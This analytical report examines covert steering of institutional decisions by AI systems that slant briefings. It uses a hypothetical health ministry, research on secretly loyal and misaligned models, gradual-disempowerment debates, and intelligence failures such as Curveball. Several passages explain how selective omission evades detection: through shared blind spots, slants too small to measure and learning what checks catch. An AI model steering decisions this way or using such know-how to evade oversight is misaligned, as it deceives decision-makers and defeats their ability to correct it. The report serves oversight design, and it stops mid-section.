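# How institutions resist information capture: redundancy, adversarial process and competing sources

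## What information capture is and why sceptics think it would fail

Governments and firms make most decisions using information that other people have gathered, sorted and condensed. A minister who awards a contract has typically read a few pages of briefing and little of the material behind it, so whoever writes the briefing has some influence over the award. Information capture means controlling an institution's decisions by controlling the information it uses to make them. It requires no bribe or change in the law, and the minister still makes the decision.

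The problem is older than computers. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026), a paper on AI in administration, describes the historical chancellor's office as the point where information became policy. It distinguishes *auctoritas*, the right to decide, from *potestas*, which it uses to mean the governing power that comes from being able to process information. AI systems now do part of the chancellor's work in firms and states by retrieving and ranking documents, summarising evidence and drafting memos.

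Some writers on AI risk fear that AI systems, or the people who control them, could move an institution's decisions for years without anyone noticing. In this report, such "covert steering" means repeatedly, deliberately and secretly slanting information to move decisions toward a goal the institution has not chosen. Sceptics reply that institutions are full of people who would catch this because it is their job or in their interest to do so.

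### A ministry and its contract

Suppose a health ministry has four years to decide whether to renew a ten-year contract for the national patient-records system. The current supplier wants renewal, while a rival whose software some hospitals already use wants an open tender. Officials use an AI system to search the files, summarise hospitals' reports and draft a monthly briefing for the minister.

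The monthly briefings lean toward the incumbent, though every sentence in them is true. They include the incumbent's outages in an annual average but describe each of the rival's outages in its own paragraph. A regional evaluation that favours the rival is eleventh in the search results, and no official opens it. The options page always lists renewal, renewal with amendments, and a tender "with an estimated delay of eighteen months". After forty-eight briefings, the minister renews the contract, thinks the case for renewal was overwhelming, and can cite documents to support it.

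The slant comes from how material is selected for the briefings, so it cannot be detected from any single one. Only someone who compares the briefings with the files, or with another account of the files, is likely to see it.

### Where the slant comes from

The briefings could read the same whether a machine, a person or nobody at all was behind the slant. The remedy would differ.

Misalignment is one possible cause. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) defines a misaligned AI as one that acts against the intent of its developer or user. Training might have left the ministry's system with a tendency to write whatever officials send back least often, or with a goal of its own that the incumbent's contract happens to serve. In this case there is no human conspirator who could confess or leak, so the useful checks are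 on the system itself. These are testing it before deployment, logging what it retrieved and what it left out, and running another developer's system on the same files. Other ministries that use the same model may also notice the same bias if they compare results.

Someone may instead have planted the slant on purpose. A hidden loyalty is a concealed disposition in an AI system to serve a particular person, firm or goal. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, call a model secretly loyal when its outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests and nobody has disclosed this to operators, auditors or users. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a short summary of that paper, adds that someone must have caused the loyalty deliberately. The culprit, who has a motive and perhaps accomplices, might be an employee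 of the developer or a contractor who adapted the model for the ministry. Whistleblowers, investigators and limits on who may alter the model therefore matter as much as testing does. Testing alone is a weak defence because, according to Kwon and colleagues, it is already possible to train such loyalties into openly downloadable models in a form that evades black-box auditing, which examines only a model's inputs and outputs.

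Information capture can also happen unintentionally, through drift. *The Chancellor Trap* describes "procedural drift" as small, cumulative changes in what reaches the decision-maker, how staff prepare the options, and which signals count as acceptable performance. Perhaps the incumbent files tidy reports that the ministry's system reads well, while the rival's hospitals send scanned letters. Or perhaps officials praise short drafts, and the evaluation with awkward findings is long. The effect on the minister is much the same as that of covert steering, although nobody is steering or has anything to conceal. Routinely comparing briefings with files would therefore do more good than an inquiry that looks for a guilty party, since there is none.

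These causes are hard to tell apart from the outside. Kwon and colleagues cite a deployed model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The LessWrong version of *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* notes that the developer, xAI, acknowledged that the behaviour was unintended and traced it to the model's knowledge of its own origins. A user who saw only the answers could not have known whether someone had deliberately made the model defer to that person.

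### The worry in "Gradual Disempowerment"

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the broadest statement of the worry. It starts from why institutions serve people at all. People influence governments and markets explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because states and firms cannot run without human labour and thought. The paper argues that this implicit influence is easy to underrate because nobody has ever seen it absent. A state funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to heed them, but it would have little incentive to ensure that they are represented if its money came mainly from taxes on AI profits.

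According to this argument, institutions depend less on people as AI takes over the work, and both kinds of influence weaken. Institutions already reward some outcomes that are bad for people, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than human staff do. Problems can also spread between institutions, as when companies that profit from replacing workers spend the money on shaping policy and public opinion. If enough institutions drift in this way together, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, which the argument's proponents consider an existential catastrophe. This could happen without any plotting by AI systems, since politicians may still make the decisions in name while asking AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law says.

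In the health ministry, officials hold the implicit influence. Officials who draft a briefing can object, stall, leak or resign, and the minister has to take that into account because the ministry cannot run without them. Once a system drafts the briefing, the minister no longer faces this constraint, which no one had ever listed as a safeguard.

The claim covers much more than information capture, and it rests on an argument about incentives with few measurements to support it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might lead to catastrophe, reasonably argues that concentrated power does not by itself establish permanent disempowerment. Such an argument also has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available correction mechanisms fail. Sceptics argue that those mechanisms would mostly work, at least against covert steering.

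### The sceptical argument

Put together, the sceptics' points make an argument with four premises.

1. Steering must be sustained. One slanted briefing seldom settles a large decision, so the slant has to persist through many documents and changes of staff.
2. Steering must stay hidden. Officials who learn that their briefings lean will discount them or get better ones.
3. Many parties gain from exposing it. Around the health ministry these include the rival bidder, the opposition in parliament, the audit office, reporters, and other AI vendors who would like the ministry's business.
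4. Exposure leads to correction. The minister reopens the decision, replaces the system, or loses office to someone who does.

If all four premises hold, covert steering is eventually discovered and corrected. The damage it does before then depends on how long discovery takes, which the premises don't specify.

The parties in premise 3 can act as checks. A check is any person, body or procedure that can notice slanted information and make the institution respond. An auditor whose reports the ministry may ignore meets only the first condition. Some checks are legal procedures. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes adapting three old ones to AI-assisted administration: the official record, review, and rules that require disclosure. It also warns that outside groups could use AI to influence or capture agencies.

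Redundancy means having several checks or sources do the same job, so that one can fail without the whole failing. Sceptics rely on it because even weak checks can add up. Suppose one check has a 2 per cent chance of catching the slant in any given monthly briefing. The slant then survives forty-eight briefings with probability 0.98^48, or about 38 per cent. With two more checks, equally good and fully independent, the figure drops to 0.98^144, or about 5 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the argument does require each look to be independent of the others. If all three checks read the same AI-written summary, they may miss the same omission every month, and 144 looks would then be little more likely to catch it than one.

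In an adversarial process, parties with opposed interests present evidence and attack each other's. Their conflict makes the process independent. If the rival bidder challenges the renewal in court, its lawyers will look for that regional evaluation because it could help their client.

No single sceptic defends all of this. Narayanan and Kapoor supply most of the material for premise 2, that steering must stay hidden, and premise 4, that exposure leads to correction. They prefer auditing and monitoring to having a person approve every AI decision, because in most settings the reviewer ends up approving decisions without scrutiny or the organisation loses to a less careful competitor. Auditing assesses, before deployment or at intervals, how well a system fulfils its stated goals. Monitoring tracks a running system and brings people in when it departs from expected behaviour. Both operate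 alongside the controls institutions already have on consequential decisions, such as financial controls and safety regulation. For harm that these safeguards do not prevent, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, the capacity of a system to deal with harm. Their measures include support for the free press, whistleblower protection, compulsory reporting of adverse events, competition between developers, and several regulators in place of one. They also forecast that AI will not meaningfully outdo trained people at persuading others to act against their own interest.

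Their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* makes the general point that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so improving its technical design cannot remove them. For example, the ministry's system may draft very well and still have no control over the audit office.

This is a reasonable case about AI accidents and loss of control, which Narayanan and Kapoor mainly had in mind, but their own examples show why it fits slanted briefings less well. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in internal validation, then missed two thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Hospitals could discover the failure because patients either developed sepsis or did not. But the health ministry never sees how the contract it did not sign would have turned out. The essay also contrasts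 transport, where it is fairly easy to trace harm to a faulty product, with social media feeds, where tracing harm is extremely hard and regulators have been slow. Slanted briefings are more like social media feeds in this respect. Narayanan and Kapoor also do not assume that the outer checks will stay healthy, since they list the decline of the free press and the concentration of power as serious risks.

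In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, Tom Davidson argues that people can deal with such problems as they emerge, which supports premise 4. He argues that a gradual process leaves time to understand it, so people will respond far more effectively later than they could now, with powerful AI to help. He also finds it hard to see how heads of state and AI company leaders could lose power without noticing if truthful AI assistants were telling them where things were heading. He adds that there are few of these leaders to coordinate, and that they would strongly want to work together.

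Davidson's optimism, though, assumes no severe misalignment. He contrasts gradual disempowerment with AI takeover and with coups by people who control AI, where the danger may become apparent too late and powerful actors would resist correction. His optimism therefore applies well to drift but hardly at all to hidden loyalty. He also makes the best case he can against his own view, in which developers stop offering truthful AI on certain topics because it makes them look bad, customers prefer flattery, and people take warnings as attacks on their side. He found this case more convincing than he had expected, but still doubted that it amounts to a large threat, partly because AI will have to be truthful wherever users can check it and the habit might generalise. In the ministry, users can check outage figures more easily than they can check whether a tender would have been the better choice.

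Commenters on Davidson's notes debated whether power can be lost without anyone noticing. One, defending the paper, pointed to the British tax authority, which still collects revenue in the king's name although the king has almost no say in it. Another objected that English kings lost their powers through rebellion, a beheading and the threat of more, and that everyone noticed. The objection is historically sound, but it is less helpful for understanding a ministry, where the power being lost is the choice of what goes on page one.

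Other commenters on *Gradual Disempowerment* argue that shareholders, board members and ministers want to keep their power, so they will ask AI advisers what a proposed arrangement would do to them and change course if the answer is bad. This supports premise 3, that many parties gain from exposure, because the victim is now one of them. But the argument requires an adviser aligned with the person who asks, and the paper's defenders expect most AI systems to be aligned with institutions instead. One imagined an adviser that confirms the problem and then declines to help with it. The adviser would also need to be separate from the system that wrote the minister's briefings, because a minister learns very little by asking a system whether its own briefings are fair.

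In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the economist Tyler Cowen's response to the paper. Cowen argues that AI systems in China and America are unlikely to collude much, that even the rich hardly collude, and that "checks and balances forever" is the more likely equilibrium. Mowshowitz replies that the paper never assumes collusion, and that a balance among AI systems need not protect people who are no longer part of it. This seems right as a defence of the paper, but Cowen's point still largely applies to covert steering, because a system loyal to the incumbent supplier can steer covertly only if the supplier's rivals don't notice or don't speak up.

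### Where the rebuttals strike

Cost pressure is a reason to doubt premise 3. The rival bidder and the opposition may gain from exposing a slant and still have no one with time to read the files. Kulveit and colleagues expect decision-makers at every level to face pressure to reduce human involvement, and expect competitors to displace those who resist. In one commenter's simple model, two teams of people and AI systems compete, and the more powerful team survives the week. The people in one team ask their AI for as much power as possible, while the people in the other ask for the same, provided that they stay in charge. That condition limits the second team's power, so the first team wins, but its people are no longer in charge. The model assumes that human control always makes a team less powerful and that losing means elimination. Those assumptions fit competing firms better than a health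 ministry, which no rival can put out of business.

Loss of expertise weakens both premise 2 and premise 4. Officials who have not opened a supplier's report in years will struggle to notice what a summary leaves out, which makes a slant easier to hide. Even if someone exposes the slant, those officials may be unable to write the briefing themselves. In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, Subramanyam Sahoo (2026) describes this loss as part of a causal chain in which each cycle that bypasses people reduces the institution's capacity for judgment, though he mostly asserts the chain rather than measuring it.

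Another rebuttal challenges the independence that redundancy needs. Kulveit's essay *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* describes a "shell game" in which people answer a worry about one system by pointing to another: the state can regulate the economy, culture can influence the state, and economic power can shape culture. Each answer is sensible alone, but together they leave out the fact that falling reliance on people affects all of these systems at once.

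These rebuttals don't refute premise 1, that steering must be sustained, but the premise has another weakness, which is that brief steering can have lasting effects. In the ministry example, the slant has to last only until the minister signs the ten-year contract.

Premise 4 also depends on how well institutions correct themselves today. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this point against Kulveit and his co-authors, whose framework assumes that institutions are sound enough to keep corrective feedback working. The sceptics assume this too, but a ministry that ignored its auditors before it bought an AI system will probably go on ignoring them.

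## Independent checks and what happens when they share a source

The sceptics' trust in many weak checks has a history in public administration. For much of the twentieth century, reformers of American government treated duplication as waste and thought that no two agencies should do the same job. The political scientist Martin Landau attacked this view in a 1969 article, *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. The article opens with a flight whose pilot landed safely despite a faulty rudder, because other features of the aircraft could compensate. Landau argues that an airliner is reliable because it is very redundant, and that a government with no duplication depends on every one of its parts working. He saw the American constitution, with its two legislative chambers and its overlapping state and federal powers, as usefully redundant too.

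Landau was borrowing from engineering. In 1956 the mathematician John von Neumann, trying to build reliable computers from unreliable vacuum tubes, proposed feeding the same data to several identical machines and accepting the majority's answer. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) explains why this appealed to engineers. If two components each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing over some period, and their failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 in 100 million. Adding the second component doubles the cost but makes failure 10,000 times less likely.

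Jonathan Bendor, another political scientist, tested the idea on city transport. His 1980 study, *Redundancy in Public Transit*, which he developed into the book *Parallel Systems* (1985), found that the San Francisco Bay Area's overlapping bus and rail agencies were more reliable together than either was alone. Two long strikes hit the buses, and mechanical trouble and labour disputes hit the trains, but the agencies were almost completely independent, so one could fail without impairing the other. But in Washington, a single agency ran both services and did better than he expected, largely because of its conservative technical design, although its managers neglected the ageing buses for years while they finished the railway. Washington also saved several million dollars a year by cutting bus routes parallel to the trains.

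The 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake damaged the Bay Bridge and forced it to close. It also shook the rail tube under the bay, but the tube did not break. Access Magazine's *Redundancy the Lesson from the Loma Prieta Earthquake* credits the tube, which had plenty of unused capacity, and the Bay Area's other bridges with keeping commuters moving.

Bendor's third case, Minneapolis-St. Paul, is closer to the health ministry. Two regional agencies there put rival transit plans before the state legislature. Their competition made the argument personal, but it also made it harder for anyone to fix the outcome in advance, and none of the participants had envisaged the design that finally emerged. Legislators were getting two accounts of the same question from different agencies, but they still had to compare them. Passengers notice on their own when a bus doesn't come, but a second account of the files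 helps a minister only if the minister compares it with the first.

### The arithmetic

The sum for the ministry's forty-eight briefings works for any numbers. If n independent checks look at each of T slanted decisions, the slant has to get past nT looks, each of which misses it with probability 1 − q:

P(hidden) = (1 − q)^(nT)

Here q is the probability that one check catches the slant in one decision, and T is the number of slanted decisions. If q = 5% and T = 50, the chance that the steering stays hidden from a single check is 0.95^50, or about 8%. With three independent checks, it falls to 0.95^150, or about 0.05%. Three poor checks are therefore almost certain to expose a long campaign, and on average they make their first catch around the seventh decision. But a single slanted decision gets past all three about 86% of the time, so they offer little protection when one decision has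 large consequences, such as the award of a ten-year contract.

Now add a probability b that every check is blind for a shared reason, such as reading the same summary:

P(hidden) = b + (1 − b)(1 − q)^(nT)

With b = 30%, the chance of staying hidden is about 35% with one check and about 30% with three. It stays at about 30% however many more checks the ministry adds, because it can't fall below b. Even if b is only 1%, the chance is about 1%, more than twenty times the figure for fully independent checks.

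It matters a great deal whether the checks go blind together. Suppose instead that each of the three has its own 30% chance of being blind, unrelated to the others'. The steering then stays hidden with probability 0.354^3, or about 4%, even though the checks are no more accurate than before and go blind just as often. A ministry with money for one more check should therefore look for one that fails for different reasons from its existing ones, even if it is a fairly poor check.

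Engineers have learned this through accidents. In 1982 a British Airways 747 lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean after flying into volcanic ash. Downer recounts that the industry had until then thought a quadruple failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of one as an instrument fault. In 1996 the guidance computer of the Ariane 5 rocket shut down when its software produced a number too big to handle, and its identical backup failed in the same way within milliseconds. The engines failed together because they shared an environment, and the computers because they shared a design. A ministry's checks could fail together for similar reasons if they rely on a common summarising layer or on AI models that make correlated errors. Like the pilots, officials who believe their checks are independent have a reason to dismiss the first report that all of them have failed.

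### How small a slant can anyone count?

Reviewers can detect a slant in a single briefing if they read the files behind it. If they only count outcomes, they need many decisions to detect it, and the smaller the slant, the more decisions they need.

Suppose an honest process would favour the incumbent in exactly half of all decisions, and an analyst knows this. Over N decisions, chance alone makes the observed share vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 0.5/√N. At the usual 5% significance level, the analyst raises the alarm if the share is at least 1.96 standard deviations from 50%. To have an 80% chance of raising it when there really is a slant (80% power), the true shift must be another 0.84 standard deviations larger, or 2.8 in all. A shift of size d is therefore detectable when d = 2.8 × 0.5/√N, which rearranges to:

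N = (1.4/d)²

It takes about 196 decisions to detect a slant that shifts the rate from 50% to 60%, and about 4,900 to detect one that shifts it from 50% to 52%. A ministry that makes fifty comparable decisions a year would need about four years to detect the larger slant and about ninety-eight to detect the smaller.

The small slant also does less harm, since it changes only one decision in fifty. This is reassuring if the decisions are about equally important. But a capable manipulator would slant only the few that matter most, and the overall share of decisions changed would barely differ.

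These figures are also optimistic, because they assume a known baseline. Nobody knows what share of health contracts ought to go to incumbents, who may win often because they are good. An analyst could estimate the baseline from older decisions, but that adds sampling error, so detecting the shift to 60% would take about 390 decisions from before the suspected steering and 390 from after it. The two periods would also have to be alike in everything else, but a ministry that installs a new AI system may change its staff, budget and suppliers in the same few years. The older decisions may have had a slant too.

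### Germany's agents in Britain

Intelligence services have long dealt with opponents who feed them false reports, and they try to protect themselves by comparing sources. During the Second World War, MI5, Britain's security service, caught or turned the spies Germany sent to Britain and had many of them keep reporting under its control. The Twenty Committee (XX in Roman numerals, hence "Double-Cross") oversaw what they could tell Germany. Its chairman, the Oxford historian J. C. Masterman, wrote the official account in 1945 and published it in 1972. He concluded that Britain had in effect run the German espionage system in the country.

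In 1944, the British controlled what looked to German intelligence like many separate sources. Juan Pujol García, a Spaniard the British called Garbo, reported on behalf of twenty-seven sub-agents, all invented. He and other controlled agents, including the Polish officer Roman Czerniawski, supplied scraps of news about a largely fictitious army group in south-east England. German analysts pieced the scraps together themselves, and fake radio traffic matched the agents' reports. Three days after the Normandy landings, Garbo reported that they were a diversion and that the main attack would come near Calais. German commanders kept strong forces there for weeks, though historians disagree about how much his message contributed to that.

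The agents' reports all had the same author. Some officers in the Abwehr, German military intelligence, doubted particular agents, but Germany never worked out that the whole network was false. The deception lasted from the committee's first meeting in January 1941 until Germany's defeat in May 1945. Masterman thought that Abwehr officers had selfish reasons not to look too closely, since an officer with a dubious agent was better off than one with none. A single spy outside British control could have contradicted the others, and MI5 took until mid-1942 to satisfy itself that there were no such spies.

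The British were also reading German messages, so they could see which reports the Germans believed and adjust the next ones. The formula leaves out this advantage because it treats q as fixed, but a steerer who can watch the checks at work can learn to lower it. A health ministry is in one respect better placed than Germany was, because it can inspect its own files, while Germany could not send anyone to Kent to check the reports.

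### Reports from Soviet-controlled agents

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, spied for Moscow from 1985 until his arrest in 1994. He betrayed the agency's Soviet agents, which allowed the KGB to send selected material back through agents it controlled. In October 1995 the CIA's director, Deutch, disclosed in *Statement to the Public on the Ames Damage Assessment* (1995) that some of the agency's most sensitive reports had come from agents it knew or suspected were under KGB control, and that it had not told the officials who read them. The Los Angeles Times, in *CIA Chief Gives New Details on Damage Done by Ames* (1995), reported that thirty-five reports came from known double agents and sixty from suspected ones. Three of these ninety-five went to the president. This went on for eight years from 1986, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *CIA Fooled by Massive Cold War Double-Agent Failure*.

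So people inside the CIA had noticed. CIA rules allowed officers to pass on such material if they labelled it. *CIA Bureau Seen as Conduit for KGB Information* (1995) cites intelligence sources who said that the secretive Soviet Division lacked the internal checks of most other divisions, so a few mid-level officers were able to leave out where the reports came from. Time's *The CIA* gives one justification, that the material was still valuable and accurate. Three former directors said that their subordinates had never told them. The agents shared a controller, and nearly everyone who relied on them also depended on one small office to disclose that fact. The practice came to light only through an inspector general's report and a damage assessment by a team independent of that office.

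Accounts differ on how much harm the reports did. Arlen Specter, the chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, said that they had exaggerated Soviet strength and might have cost billions of dollars in needless weapons. Deutch put the effect on weapons programmes between negligible and marginal. Intelligence sources told the Los Angeles Times that the Pentagon takes so many years to develop a weapon that a small amount of disinformation could hardly change the result. If they were right, the case partly supports the sceptics, because the Pentagon's other sources and slow procedures limited the effect of a slant that nobody had exposed. But the CIA was judging its own failure, and Specter and the committee's vice chairman objected that it had not fully reviewed all the reports and that the State Department had taken no part in its survey of readers.

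### Curveball

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies stated with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons. The claim rested largely on reports of mobile factories, almost all of which came from one Iraqi chemical engineer, codenamed Curveball, who had made them up. The official inquiry by the WMD Commission found in its 2005 *Case Study* that a Pentagon intelligence service had circulated almost 100 of his reports between January 2000 and September 2001. The foreign service that handled him would not give the Americans direct access to him.

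The October estimate cited three sources besides Curveball, each with a single report on the mobile factories. One of them later recanted. The CIA and a foreign service had already judged another to be a fabricator, but nobody withdrew his report, and analysts began using it again within months of the warning. A CIA official objected that the supporting photographs and documents showed only that Curveball had been to certain places, or that his account matched what anyone could read in open sources. The volume of reporting also made the claims more persuasive. The Commission observed that daily reports to the president on one topic seem to confirm one another even when they all have the same source.

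The analysts also shared an assumption, and adding more analysts who held it would not have helped. Iraq had hidden weapons before, so they read missing evidence as a sign of good hiding. When imagery showed a wall across the path that Curveball's trailers supposedly took, analysts speculated that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to deceive them.

In May 2000 a Defense Department officer on loan to the CIA met Curveball and was worried afterwards about his reliability. In April 2002 a second foreign service warned that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. That autumn, according to the CIA division chief who dealt with the service holding Curveball, its representative said privately that he might be a fabricator. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, heard none of this before he presented the mobile factories to the United Nations in February 2003. The CIA withdrew the reports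 in May 2004, more than a year after the invasion. The Los Angeles Times found that the agency had punished in-house critics who offered proof that Curveball had lied.

Downer points out a weakness of redundant machines that helps explain this. Some part has to choose between components when their outputs differ, and if engineers duplicate that part, they need another to choose between the duplicates. In December 2002 an executive assistant to the CIA's deputy director had that role. He called a meeting at which one official argued heatedly that Curveball was unreliable and a weapons analyst argued just as hard that he was reliable. The assistant thought the analyst knew the case best, and his draft summary played down the doubts.

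An outside body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), did much better with another claim about Iraq, that the country had arranged to buy uranium from Niger. Three reports from a foreign intelligence service rested on the same forged documents. The CIA did not examine the documents for months after copies reached the US embassy in Rome. The IAEA had no earlier judgement to defend, and when it received the documents, it examined them and saw at once that they were forgeries. Among other errors, they gave 7 July 2000 as a Wednesday, when it was a Friday.

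These cases are famous because the checks failed, so they do not show how often intelligence services catch a false source in the first month. Secrecy also made checking harder than it would be in most ministries.

### When checkers rely on each other

The CIA division chief who heard that Curveball might be a fabricator and the Pentagon service that circulated Curveball's reports each relied on checks that others were supposed to make. The chief thought at first that the warning was "no big deal" because he assumed that other reporting supported the case. The Pentagon service saw itself only as a conduit and left it to analysts to judge whether the reports were true.

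In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan warned against simply adding guards at nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He described three ways extra guards can reduce security. They can introduce a common-cause failure, such as a guard who works for the attackers. They can encourage shirking, where each guard leaves the work to the others. And they can lead managers to overcompensate by taking risks they would otherwise avoid. In the health ministry, a minister might read the papers less carefully because the auditors have already checked them.

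Sagan illustrated shirking with a model in which a lone guard is 75% effective and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so six guards are completely ineffective. Bunn (2004) replied in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that this result depends on subtracting a fixed amount. If each added guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95, this collapse does not occur. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds under each assumption.

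| Guards | Subtract 15 points each time | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn finds multiplication more plausible, since many sites employ large guard forces and the people who run them evidently don't think that a handful of guards makes each one useless. He adds that larger numbers can improve individual effort, because guards who expect to win are less likely to run away. A larger force can also require two people to be present wherever one traitor could cause a disaster. But neither Bunn nor Sagan had data on the real shape of the curve.

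Later work has also been mostly theoretical. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a security system and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including common-cause failure. *Redundancy and Reliability*, a short economic model, shows that free-riding alone can make a larger team less reliable, unless each new member makes monitoring sufficiently easier for the others. In political science, Michael Ting's *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003) criticised earlier work for treating what agencies do as given, when agencies choose how hard to work and may have different goals from their political masters.

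The formula for hidden steering gives a rough idea of how severe shirking must be to cancel the benefit of extra checks. Suppose that three checks replace one and each cuts its effort to a third, so that q falls from 5% to about 1.7%. The chance that the steering survives fifty decisions is then about 8%, the same as with the single check. If effort falls by less than this, the ministry is better off with three checks, although shirking can still waste much of the money spent on them. Shirking is also less likely among rivals. An auditor may relax because a colleague is reading the same file, but a losing bidder wants the contract and has little reason to leave the search to the audit office.

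Bunn's remedy for the lack of data was to use the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already stage to test their guards. A ministry could do something similar by planting known omissions in practice briefings and recording which checks catch them. Each check's catch rate would provide an estimate of q. If all the checks missed the same omissions more often than chance would predict, the ministry would have found a shared blind spot.

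## Political oppositions, opposing lawyers and competing advisers

Courts, parliaments and some presidents have long relied on self-interested parties, like the losing bidder, to bring out facts that a neutral official might never look for. Economists have worked out when this should succeed, and the conditions are stricter than the sceptics' argument suggests.

### What a supplier's silence gives away

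Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked whether competition between interested parties brings out everything a decision-maker needs to know. They assumed verifiable evidence, which a party can withhold but cannot falsify without getting caught. They found that a shrewd and well-informed decision-maker may not need competition, because they can draw conclusions from a party's silence.

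Suppose the incumbent's system loses one, two, three, four or five days a year to outages. The minister thinks each figure equally likely, and the incumbent can either prove the true figure or keep quiet. If the minister took silence to mean the average, three days, an incumbent with one or two would gain by showing its records. Silence would then mean three, four or five days, an average of four, so an incumbent with three would show its records too. That leaves four and five, and an incumbent with four would rather prove it than let the minister assume four and a half. Only an incumbent with five days has nothing to gain from showing its records, so the minister can read silence as five.

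This works only if the minister knows that the incumbent has the records and could easily produce them, and knows which decision the incumbent wants. *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games* (Rappoport, 2025) shows that the more evidence a decision-maker expects a party to have, the more sceptical the decision-maker is of incomplete disclosure. For example, a minister who knows that hospitals log every outage will ask where the logs are if they are left out. In a 2021 laboratory experiment, Jin, Luca and Martin also found that people tend to infer too little from silence, even when they have been told the rules.

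Officials may withhold evidence to limit how far a leader changes policy. Denisenko, Hafer and Landa (2024), in *Competence and Advice*, model an adviser who has verifiable evidence and prefers policy to stay closer to the status quo than the leader does. The leader changes policy further on evidence from an adviser known to be competent, so competent advisers may withhold more.

An AI system with a hidden loyalty to the incumbent is even harder to deal with, because the minister thinks it is neutral and so has no reason to suspect that its omissions are deliberate.

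Competition can protect a minister who does none of this reasoning and believes whatever evidence arrives. If the incumbent hides its outages, the rival has good reason to produce the hospital logs that prove them, and if the rival's system is worse, the incumbent will prove that. Milgrom and Roberts found that when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or eliminate the decision-maker's need for prior knowledge and strategic sophistication. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) state the condition that at least one party must want the decision-maker to know the truth, whatever it is.

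The two bidders don't meet this condition for some facts. For example, neither would tell the minister that hospitals could keep their old systems for another five years at a third of the cost.

A party must also have access to the evidence that hurts its opponent. Gentzkow and Kamenica imagine two drug companies that can each reveal how well their own drug works, but not the other's. Half the customers always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if they think a drug will probably work for them. If neither company reveals anything, each sells to 25% of customers. If only one reveals, its share falls to 20% and its rival's rises to 40%, because customers who learn that the first drug won't help them switch to the second. If both reveal, each sells to 34%. Each company does better by revealing nothing, whatever the other does, so customers learn nothing. If the companies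 colluded, both would reveal, because each would sell to 34% instead of 25%, and customers would learn more. If each company could publish results about the other's drug, full disclosure would be an equilibrium.

The bidders are in the same position as the drug companies if commercial secrecy limits each of them to evidence about its own software. The rival can expose the incumbent only if it can see the hospitals' logs or the regional evaluation. Gentzkow and Kamenica also note that when parties take turns disclosing information, each may keep quiet for fear of what the other would reveal next. Two suppliers with poor outage records, for example, might both avoid mentioning outages.

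### Why advocates search harder

Often somebody has to find the evidence before the parties can present it. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, argue that two advocates with opposed interests will do this better or more cheaply than one neutral investigator. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003), in *Sequential Advocacy*, explain why. An employer usually can't observe how hard an investigator looked, only what the decision-maker eventually did, so it has to tie rewards to decisions. If one investigator finds evidence for both sides, the two cancel out, and he gets the same decision and the same reward as if he had found nothing.

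Suppose the minister will renew a contract for ten years if there is evidence only for renewal, hold a tender if there is evidence only for a tender, and otherwise extend the contract by one year. Each search for one kind of evidence costs £10,000 and succeeds 30% of the time. A neutral investigator who gets a bonus whenever the minister renews or holds a tender will stop after finding evidence for one of them, because evidence for both would lead to the one-year extension and lose him the bonus. A bonus for the one-year extension would not help, because he could earn it without searching.

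The ministry could instead give the job to two advocates, each of whom gets a bonus only if the minister chooses that advocate's option. An advocate who searches wins when his search succeeds and the other's fails, which happens 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of the time. A bonus of £10,000/0.21, or about £47,600, is just enough to make searching worthwhile, and on average the ministry pays each advocate the £10,000 his search costs. If the ministry could make a single investigator decide in advance how many searches to do, it could get him to do both too, but it would need a bonus of about £83,300 and would pay him £35,000 on average for £20,000 of work.

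This is one argument for having opposing lawyers in court instead of a judge who investigates alone. Losing bidders need no bonus scheme because they are competing for the contract, but a bidder with little hope of winning has little reason to pay for the search.

Governments also use advocates internally. Beniers and colleagues describe how, in most European countries, spending ministries first argue for larger budgets and the finance ministry then looks for cuts. When both sides search at the same time, an early discovery by one can discourage the other, which can then do no better than a draw. The employer therefore has to reward draws, but this also rewards idleness, because a draw also results when neither side finds anything. Taking turns avoids this problem but either slows the decision or leaves less time for each search.

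### When the minister cannot check the claims

Much advice to ministers is judgement that no document could prove, such as a forecast of how long a tender would delay the new system. Economists call an unverifiable claim "cheap talk" if making it carries no expense or penalty. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) studies a decision-maker who hears cheap talk from two perfectly informed but biased experts.

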